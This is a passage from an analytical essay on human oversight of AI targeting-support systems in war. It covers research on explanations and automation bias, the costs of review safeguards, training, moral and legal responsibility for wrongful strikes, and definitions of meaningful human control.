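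A simple model calculates the score directly from the weights the reviewer sees. For a complex model, developers often use a separate method such as LIME, which makes many small changes to the data, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The reviewer then sees the formula's weights, which may poorly describe how the complex model produced the score, particularly when traits matter only in combination.

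The software can also show similar cases, such as three known fighters whose phone records resemble the repairman's. These examples can be very persuasive, but a fair comparison would also include innocent people with the same pattern, and there may be hundreds of them. The comparison is even less fair if the three people labelled as fighters were actually clerks.

Confidence figures are useful only if they are calibrated. Bansal and colleagues found that their language model's confidence was poorly calibrated and had to correct it using examples with known answers, which an army in a new city may lack. After the correction, seven of the software's eight mistakes in each of two 50-question tasks were among the 25 answers it was least confident about.

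*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an officer guards a military camp using a screen that combines weights with confidence. People are moving near the camp, and the software rates "playing" and "running" about equally likely and "digging" somewhat less so. The officer uses these figures and a close-up image to recognise children at play. The scenario doesn't show how often real officers would get this right.

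A language model can also write out reasons for a recommendation, but those reasons may not describe the computation that produced it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Developers of explanation methods seldom check whether the methods help anyone, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a paper funded by the US Defense Department.

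### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and, after a screening test, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the software was about as accurate as people, whereas in earlier experiments it had usually been much more accurate. In one earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the software 87 per cent, and people with the software's help 75 per cent. When software is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will improve their results, whether or not they understand its reasons.

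In the beer task, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the software 84 per cent. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. When the software also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. In the beer and law-school tasks, people who saw an explanation of the software's answer did better when the software was right and worse when it was wrong. One of the researchers, not the software, wrote the law-school explanations with the help of a textbook, and made up a supporting argument for each wrong answer.

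The book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the software's mistakes in that task were obvious to most people. Participants may have come to trust the software less because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that a target reviewer rarely gets.

The researchers also tried highlighting the arguments on both sides when the software was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Of the 25 uncertain answers in each set of reviews, 18 were correct, so people who became more sceptical of all of them would have rejected many correct ones.

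Explanations worked better in some of the experiments that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

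The highlighted route made people less likely to follow wrong answers in the largest mazes but had no measurable effect in the small and medium ones. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, whereas in a large maze checking a route takes much less work than finding one. A written route ("left, up, right") was tedious to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

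Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. Fear of criticism can have a similar effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a study in which Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to answer only for a tracking task did not help.

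A maze differs from a target file because a route through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. If the software explains that the repairman scored 83 because he swaps SIM cards and calls members of the armed group, the reviewer can confirm both facts and still approve the wrong man. For buildings, an explanation closer to the maze's blue line is possible. Staff would have had a better chance of noticing the school at Minab if their screens had shown the old record next to a recent, detailed picture of the site.

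More recent experiments give little reason to change this conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Written explanations raised this figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the paper found no measurable difference between their effects on right and wrong advice, and it warns against concluding that people had learned to tell the two apart. People who agree more often with an AI that is usually right will score higher even if they notice no more of its mistakes.

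In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The correlation for explanations was only 0.26. It is also unclear whether looking at the evidence reduced reliance or people who already doubted the AI went looking for the evidence.

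### Making people think before they agree

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people would notice more of an AI's mistakes if they had to think first. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions.

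| | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the designs also led people to reject some good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. On a list of 1,000 targets with 100 mistakes, changes of the same size would prevent 16 wrong attacks and about 45 correct ones. An army might well accept that trade-off, because a wrong attack can kill civilians while a rejected target may come up again. But these results come from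 a quiz about food, so they can't be relied on to predict the actual numbers for targeting.

People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. If an army let its reviewers choose their favourite screen, it could easily end up with the least safe one. On average, the forcing designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait works better than making them answer first.

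Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. That task is closer than the food quiz to reviewing a target score, because both involve judging how dangerous a person is, and the answer isn't visible in a picture.

### What the safeguards would cost

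If an ordinary review takes three minutes, 1,000 recommendations take 50 hours. The table shows roughly how much time six safeguards take, using invented figures where no one has measured them.

| Safeguard | Extra work per 1,000 recommendations | Good recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age and origin of each record | 1.4 hours, at five seconds a page, plus any new pictures | Few, if reviewers check old records instead of rejecting them |
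| Make reviewers wait 30 seconds | 8 hours | About 45, at the average rate for the food quiz's forcing designs |
| Ask for an answer before showing the score | 50 hours, if reviewers also judge 1,000 people who were not flagged | About 45, at the same rate |
| Prompt reviewers to consider contrary evidence | 17 hours, at one minute each | Unknown |
| Add a blind second review | 50 hours | About 43, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% |
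| Plant 50 test cases | 2.5 hours | None directly |

Most of the evidence on explanations and forcing designs comes from studies of civilians. *Black Box Warfare* tested extra source data on Israeli military personnel, but the published summaries don't show whether it helped them reject mistaken strikes. Kahn and colleagues had all their West Point cadets answer before seeing any advice, so their experiment can't show whether answering first made a difference.

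**Age and origin of data.** Suppose 300 of the 1,000 records are more than five years old and 30 of those are wrong. A reviewer who rejected every old record would stop 30 mistakes but lose 270 good targets. If she ordered a new picture for each one instead, she might lose hardly any, but somebody would have to supply 300 pictures. She also needs the date of the original observation, because if a clerk copied a ten-year-old report into a new database last week, the page may show last week's date. If she can see where reports came from, she can also discover that two apparently separate ones came from the same informer.

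**Delay.** Participants in the food quiz could study the meal while they waited, but a reviewer who spends 30 seconds looking at a loading message learns nothing. She should have the raw records open during the wait. If her superiors still expect the same number of decisions per shift, she may make up the lost time by reading less afterwards.

Having a reviewer answer before she sees the score takes much more work in targeting than in a quiz. Hiding the score doesn't give her an independent view if she knows that the software has flagged everyone whose file she sees. An army would have to mix in files on people the software had not flagged. It would also have to assemble all the files in the same way, because a page full of suspicious contacts gives away the score.

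Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two kinds of prompt to help reviewers consider contrary evidence. A "reflection machine" shows the reviewer a question, such as what else could explain the data. A "defeater" displays a reason for doubt, either that a source is unreliable or that other evidence contradicts the recommendation. For the repairman, the question might be what jobs involve calls from hundreds of strangers, and the defeater might show how few of his contacts have any link to the armed group. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, gives the idea some support by citing research in which people questioned an AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

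Jovchevski and colleagues argue from existing research and do not test the prompts themselves. They accept that reviewers may learn to click through the questions, that too many warnings could overwhelm them, and that neither tool suits decisions made in seconds. They suggest follow-up questions that are hard to predict and depend on what the reviewer writes. Prompts could also cause errors of omission. A reviewer used to seeing contrary evidence may assume there is none when the screen shows nothing, much as some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about stale records.

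In a blind second review, the second reviewer judges the file without knowing the score or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the mistakes and rejects 5 per cent of the good targets, and the army attacks only if both approve. If the reviewers' errors are independent, adding the second reviewer cuts the mistakes that get through from 40 to 16 but raises the number of good targets rejected from 45 to 88. If both reviewers read the same page and miss the same mistakes, the second review takes another 50 hours and catches no more mistakes. Keeping reviewers apart may at least stop them from leaving the work to each other, as Skitka's paired students may have done.

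Airport security services project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags to see whether screeners notice them. An army could test reviewers in the same way by hiding false files among real ones. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50 false files, her catch rate would probably be between 46 and 74 per cent. She would also see mistakes more often, which might keep her alert as the software improved and made fewer of them. The test would need to include genuine targets, or she could get a perfect result by rejecting everyone. The estimate will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. The army would also need a reliable way to withdraw every false file before anyone acted on it.

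### What training can do

Telling people to be careful is a weak substitute for training. In a CSET paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Drivers received no training with the update and could ignore the instructions.

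Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that require people to show they understand a system before they use it. They also contrast the US Army's procedures for the Patriot, which favoured trusting the system, with the US Navy's for Aegis, which favoured the human operator. The Navy's procedures still didn't prevent the Vincennes accident.

There is limited evidence that teaching people about bias reduces it. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on such remedies, cites criticism of the methods used in studies of this teaching. It also describes an experiment in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its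 advice, right or wrong. Letting reviewers adjust the software as part of their training could therefore make them more likely to accept its errors.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that soldiers can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what it does. By practical judgement they mean an ability to see what matters in a situation without relying on a rule. In their example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person reviewing the footage sees that he has no weapon. Judgement works well there because the evidence is in the video, but a reviewer given a summary of phone records has much less to judge from.

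Wood and Rebera also say that judgement can run out, which is a reason to limit how many files a person reviews in one shift. They believe many of the qualities they want to train can't be measured, but an army could measure some of the results by planting false and genuine files before and after a course. If rejections of both rose equally after the course, it would have made reviewers more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes.

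## Who decides, and who answers for a mistake?

Even a well-trained reviewer with a good screen will let some wrong targets through. The army can then hold the person who approved the strike responsible for the mistake, but some critics of AI targeting argue that this person may not have decided anything.

### Can an approval be empty?

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To decide to attack someone, a person needs access to the reasons for attacking him.
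2. The approver doesn't have the reasons behind the target score.
3. Approving the score is therefore not, by itself, a decision.

An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target only ratifies a recommendation, without verifying anything.

The first premise is partly true. If a reviewer would have approved any name the software sent her, her judgement made no difference to who died. But the premise is too strong, because people properly rely on many things they can't explain.

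A doctor may treat a patient based on a blood test whose chemistry she can't explain. She has other grounds for trusting it. Researchers have tried the test on patients like hers and published its error rates. If the result doesn't fit the symptoms, she can order a second test that works differently, and if the treatment fails, she will probably find out.

An intelligence officer may likewise act on a tip without knowing how the informant came by it. The officer may know that the informant's last eight tips were right, and can ask the informant what he saw and when, and whether he has a grudge against the person he named.

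Wood and Rebera compare working with an opaque system to handling an animal. A skilled handler can't see how the animal reaches its conclusions, but has learned the signs that it is confused or near its limits. Learning them takes practice with known answers, as when the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog works with samples that a trainer has hidden and learns when to trust the dog. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that a user without such experience may have little reason to trust an opaque system, because she doesn't understand how it works and so can never fully predict what it will do.

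The first premise is more plausible if it allows for second-hand reasons. A person can base a decision on a result she can't explain if she has good evidence that the source is reliable in similar cases and a real chance to notice and reject an exception. Whether an approver has both is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between armies and even between shifts.

B. spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. His only reason to approve them was that someone else's sample check had found the list 90 per cent right. He couldn't tell from that figure whether a particular man was an exception, and he checked nothing about the man except his sex, so his approvals meant almost nothing.

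The Israeli military describes its procedures very differently. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, says the systems are used only in early intelligence work. It says later stages include corroboration, oversight and review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law. An approver who received the results of that work would have reasons for her decision that don't depend on the score, so the second premise would be false in her case.

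Another objection is that people can't always explain their judgements either. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding detailed explanations only from machines may be a double standard. An experienced analyst who says a man "looks wrong" has explained very little. This is a good reason to demand better grounds from the analyst too. But the objection doesn't help an approver who can question the analyst and has nobody to ask about the score.

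An empty approval does not make the approver innocent. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that when those in power withhold a system's reasons from its users, the users have no control over its output and so are not responsible for it. That seems right about the output, but an approver who is free to refuse still controls whether anyone acts on it, and she may be at fault for approving a score without adequate grounds. How serious the fault is depends largely on whether she could have obtained better grounds.

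### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. That person protects the system's reputation, and can end up in this role by accident or by design.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

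Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but the designers had given them a misleading control room, managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging, and workers had instructions to test the valves in a way that cut corners. She makes a similar case for the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people.

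A target reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose an army punished B. for approving a man who turned out to be a civilian, but took no action against the superiors who had told B. to check only the target's sex. B. would be taking the blame for their procedure. The inquiry into the Minab school strike carries a similar risk. If it blamed only the staff who reportedly relied too much on Maven, and not the commanders who reportedly overrode warnings, it would be blaming the people with less power to change the plan.

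We can't use Elish's idea to decide in advance who deserves blame. A reviewer who has an hour, the raw records and permission to refuse has considerable control, so she is to blame if she approves the repairman as a target without opening his file.

### The responsibility gap

The opposite worry is that nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so there may be no one to hold responsible.

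In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. He argues that the programmers can't foresee everything the weapon will learn, the commander doesn't control which targets it picks, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Because he thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

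With decision-support systems, a person approves each attack, but this prevents a responsibility gap only if she actually assesses the target. If she just accepts the system's score, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed for a mistake. An army that blames her anyway makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

Bode uses the idea of "distributed agency", where agency means the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, this ability comes from the interaction between the two, and that studying either alone will miss it. How much of it the person keeps varies. An analyst who uses software to search the raw records for evidence on both sides keeps most of the choice, while one with a ranked list and a few seconds per name keeps little, even though she still formally makes the decision. Because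 many people and systems work together in a modern army, control can also shift towards the machines without anyone choosing this.

Bode recognises that this is awkward for the law, which depends on having human beings to hold accountable. Wood and Rebera argue that machines only execute processes and do not decide anything. In their view, people may have to redistribute responsibility among themselves when software takes over part of a job, but the responsibility never disappears. The two views can be reconciled, because software can heavily influence a decision, as Bode describes, without being the kind of thing that can be guilty.

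### The people who chose the system

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that armies can often predict how many mistakes they will make, even if they can't predict each one. In the invented city, 45 per cent of the names on the loose list are wrong. The officer who chose that threshold doesn't know which names they are, but he can find out roughly how many there will be. His ignorance doesn't excuse him, just as a general who shells a street knowing that nearly half the houses contain only civilians isn't excused by not knowing which houses they are.

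Several people make choices of this kind before the reviewer sees a name.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What they could know about the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to label as a member in the training data | Developers and intelligence officers | A broad definition will put clerks on the list |
| Where to set the threshold | Senior officers | Roughly what share of names will be wrong, if anyone has tested it |
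| What reviewers must check, and how fast | Commanders | Which mistakes the check can't catch |
| Whether to pass a particular name | The reviewer | What the page shows, and how little she has checked |
| Whether to attack | The approver | The summary, the expected harm to civilians and the procedure behind them |

This reply is weaker if nobody has measured the error rate, for instance when the army has just entered a new city. But someone still chose to field the software without that measurement. Wood and Rebera think the default should be not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and that a commander who doesn't understand what mistakes the system might make shouldn't use it at all.

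If any officer in B.'s position would have approved the same names under the same instructions, replacing him would save nobody. In that sense, blind approval under orders is the institution's fault, but the officer may still be to blame as well. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) allows a defence of superior orders for war crimes only in narrow circumstances, and never if the order was manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but a junior officer might find it much harder to see what is wrong with an order to trust a list that is supposedly right nine times in ten.

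The state also answers for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including those that involve AI, according to the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). It may owe an apology or compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This responsibility can be hard to enforce. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, noted that four and a half months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still issued no official statement on it.

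### What the law of war requires

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties. The United States and Israel have not joined it but accept the core of these duties as customary law, though they dispute some details.

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. For armed groups without uniforms, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only members with a continuous combat role count as fighters, but some states take a broader view. The view adopted determines whether scoring a clerk on the group's payroll as a fighter is correct or a mistake.

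Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one. The treaty doesn't give a percentage, and states disagree about how much doubt is enough to require this.

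Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, stresses that this requires a commander's judgement in context. She worries that software will reduce that judgement to arithmetic, and sees an earlier step towards this in the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths that armies use in planning strikes.

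### A high score and 20 seconds

Suppose a reviewer has 20 seconds to check a man with a score of 90, using a recording of his voice. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses Lavender to examine the duty to verify, and divides the work into three tasks: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Here, the army has already decided which kinds of people it may attack, and the software has classified the man as one of them. Hearing a male voice slightly reduces the chance that the army has the wrong person, but it is no evidence that the army's definition of a target is lawful or that this man meets it.

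Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on why she has only 20 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute because they thought a missile was heading for them. A suspected junior militant at home with his family is usually a less urgent threat, and his name may have been on the list for weeks. If the army could have given each name half an hour, its own quota doesn't prove that a longer check was impossible. The army could argue that its analysts had more urgent work or that delay would let fighters escape. Those reasons count, but it would have to show that they applied to these targets, and that duty falls mainly on the commanders who planned the procedure.

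The rule on doubt is harder to apply to a score. If any possibility of error counted as doubt, hardly any attack on a fighter out of uniform would be lawful. But an army whose list is 55 per cent right can't seriously claim to have no doubt about a man it knows only from that list. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a list that is 90 per cent right. How easily the doubt could be resolved also seems relevant. A reviewer who still has a 10 per cent doubt after a full investigation is in a better position than one who has the same doubt because nobody investigated.

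Judging whether a strike is proportionate requires facts that the score doesn't contain, such as who else is in the house. It also depends on correct identification, because killing a man who was never a fighter brings no military advantage. An army can use a fixed limit of 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant to decide which strikes need a general's approval. But a strike below the limit isn't automatically lawful, since even 14 deaths may be excessive for a man of little importance.

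Armed forces are supposed to deal with these questions over a whole targeting cycle, so a defender of the 20-second check could say it was only one step. Dorsey divides the cycle into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the result, and finds that software now helps particularly with developing targets, analysing which weapons could be used and carrying out the attack. Dorsey and Bo challenge the common assumption that software's errors are not critical because someone will correct them later in the cycle. They examine how the duty to take precautions works within the cycle and argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. When the army used Lavender, it reportedly weakened several checks at once, and each change may have looked tolerable to someone who expected the other checks to work.

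### When the mistake is honest

Breaking these duties doesn't automatically make anyone a criminal. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks what criminal responsibility a person would bear for wrongly trusting a machine. In his example, an armed drone misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and requests permission to fire, and its operator approves.

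Under the ICC's statute, the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent and knowledge. The operator must have meant to attack civilians, which he can't have done if he believed the car was military. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and it means that an element of the crime is missing, not that a crime is excused. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may doubt the honesty of a very unreasonable one. Mistaking one civilian for another is no defence, since the attacker still meant to attack a civilian.

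Automation bias therefore tends to protect the operator. If he trusts the machine completely, he doesn't know that the people in the car are civilians, and carelessness alone doesn't make him guilty of this crime.

Coco considers several ways round this result. McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an operator who thought it highly probable that the target was civilian and avoided finding out so that he could deny knowing. No ICC judgment has endorsed the proposal, and Coco doubts that it would supply the intent to attack civilians. Prosecutors could instead charge the separate crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm. But the ICC's rules require the accused to have judged for himself that the harm would be excessive, and an operator who accepted the machine's estimate probably made no such judgement.

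Legal authorities disagree about whether recklessness is enough for criminal liability. A reckless person accepts the possibility that something will happen without being certain that it will. The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocol includes recklessness in the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that approach. But an ICC pre-trial chamber held in 2009 that the court's general standard requires something close to certainty. Some later ICC judgments have been more flexible and treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

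Even the broader standard would not cover every operator. Coco points out that an operator who trusts the machine completely isn't aware of any risk, so he isn't reckless in the usual sense. A law against negligence could cover him, because it asks whether he fell below the standard of a reasonable person. Coco suggests that states consider such a law, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Sentences could be lower than for deliberate crimes. He acknowledges that it may be unfair to punish people for mistakes they didn't recognise. Such punishment could also create more moral crumple zones if courts imposed it on reviewers who had no means of checking.

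Unlike Coco's trusting operator, the officers who used Lavender knew about the 10 per cent error rate. An officer could still honestly say of each target that he thought the man was probably a militant. That would make a charge of intentionally attacking civilians hard to prove at the ICC, but the case would be much stronger in a court that accepted recklessness.

A commander's knowledge looks different because he approves attacks in bulk. If each of 100 targets independently has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 are correct is less than one in 30,000, so he can be practically certain that the campaign will kill some wrongly identified people. But it is far from clear that a court would treat this near-certainty as an intention to attack civilians, because he would much prefer every target to be a militant.

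### Command responsibility

Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is also criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for the person who carries out the attack, so command responsibility seems a promising way to hold officers responsible for setting up a bad procedure.

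This rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A reviewer who made an honest mistake probably hasn't, and on the orthodox view her commander is then not responsible under the rule. The software can't count as the subordinate instead, because a subordinate has to be a human being. Coco describes a minority proposal by Buchan and Tsagourias to count any prohibited act as a crime for this purpose, whoever or whatever carried it out. Courts have not adopted it.

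A prosecutor could instead charge the commander for his own acts. The ICC's statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. A commander who knew that certain people on the list were civilians, and passed their names to a trusting reviewer, could be guilty even if the reviewer was not. But he would need the required intent and knowledge, so this wouldn't cover a commander who was only careless. National military law may cover him, because it can punish an officer for neglecting his duties without proof of a war crime.

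### When every target is lawful

All these rules concern mistakes or excessive harm. Shereshevsky describes a danger that would remain even if the software made no mistakes. The law of war doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find enough targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems remove much of the restraint that came from the difficulty of finding targets.

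In his illustration, analysts working by hand find 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each attack lawfully kills one civilian on average and the army attacks every target, civilian deaths rise from 100 to 18,250 a year without any unlawful strikes. The proportionality rule doesn't prevent this, because it compares the harm and advantage of each attack, not the totals for the war.

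A person can also decline to kill a lawful target. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an enemy who may lawfully be killed but is found bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Some soldiers who found such an enemy have not fired. Better compliance with the law would not replace that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky make a related point that critics can't rule out autonomous weapons one day complying with the law, so the value of choosing not to use force needs separate attention. A reviewer who sees only a score and an address has little chance to make that choice.

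Shereshevsky outlines a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable. He admits that "high value" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The rule might also give armies a reason to hide their use of software or return to less accurate methods.

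This part of Shereshevsky's work is theoretical, unlike his experiment with Israeli personnel, and he leaves open whether destruction would be lower without the software. An army determined to destroy as much as possible might use older methods and bomb larger areas with less information. More restrained commanders could use the same software to choose the ten most important targets and leave the rest alone. The reviewer has almost no influence over which of these happens, since she can reject a name but can't decide how many targets the campaign needs.

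## What would make human control meaningful, and what do the rules require?

A reviewer who can only accept or reject names has some control over who dies, though possibly very little. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have tried to define how much control is enough. Most were thinking of weapons that choose their own targets, not software that recommends targets to a person.

### Where the phrase came from

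Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, is named after the provision of the 1977 protocol that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. The group replied that the government needed to explain what a person would have to do, and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons took up the phrase the following year, perhaps partly because they could support it without agreeing on a definition.

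In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. This is close to how B. described approving Lavender's targets. In related work, Moyes wrote that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and accountability. By this standard, the phone repairman's reviewer could have plenty of time and still lack control, because nobody had told her how the software treats SIM cards.

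Governments have mostly preferred other terms to "meaningful human control". Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked from a shared draft, and the December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Not all campaigners objected to the change. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argued that the description of such control matters more than the term, and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it. Others were more concerned about the wording, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session whose title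 ends with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. In their version, the process can include software, its users and the procedures they follow. They set two conditions for control.

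- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who is able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the results.

In the repairman's case, the reason to spare him is that the armed group's members are only his customers. Tracking fails if the army would attack him whether he repaired phones or carried messages for the group. The score needn't reflect this difference if reviewers routinely call someone who knows the street, because the system as a whole, which includes the reviewers, then responds to the reason.

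An army could test for tracking with pairs of files that describe the same man, where only one file includes a photograph of his shop. Suppose 100 reviewers see each version. If 90 approve the file without the photograph and 88 approve the file with it, the photograph makes almost no difference. If approvals fall from 90 to 20, the reviewers are responding to a reason that matters. The test covers only facts in the file, so it can't reveal that intelligence staff never photograph shops.

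By B.'s account, the procedure for junior militants checked a target's sex but not whether a militant had given his phone to his brother. It therefore failed the tracking condition for the mistake B. said was most common. It may still have met the tracing condition, which concerns who is responsible, because B.'s superiors chose the rule and had the results of the sample check.

At Minab, tracking failed because a playground visible from above had no effect on the target record. It is unclear whether tracing also failed, since that depends partly on whether a commander saw a warning that the record was old.

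The weak point of this theory is the word "relevant". A commander's wish for more names is also a reason, and an army that lowers the threshold on slow days is responding to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but a general and a victim's family may disagree about which of those count. The conditions also don't settle how reliably a system must respond, and no system of people and machines always does. The theory does explain why adding another approver, even a senior one, may achieve nothing. An officer who would sign either version of the repairman's file doesn't make the system more responsive.

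### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

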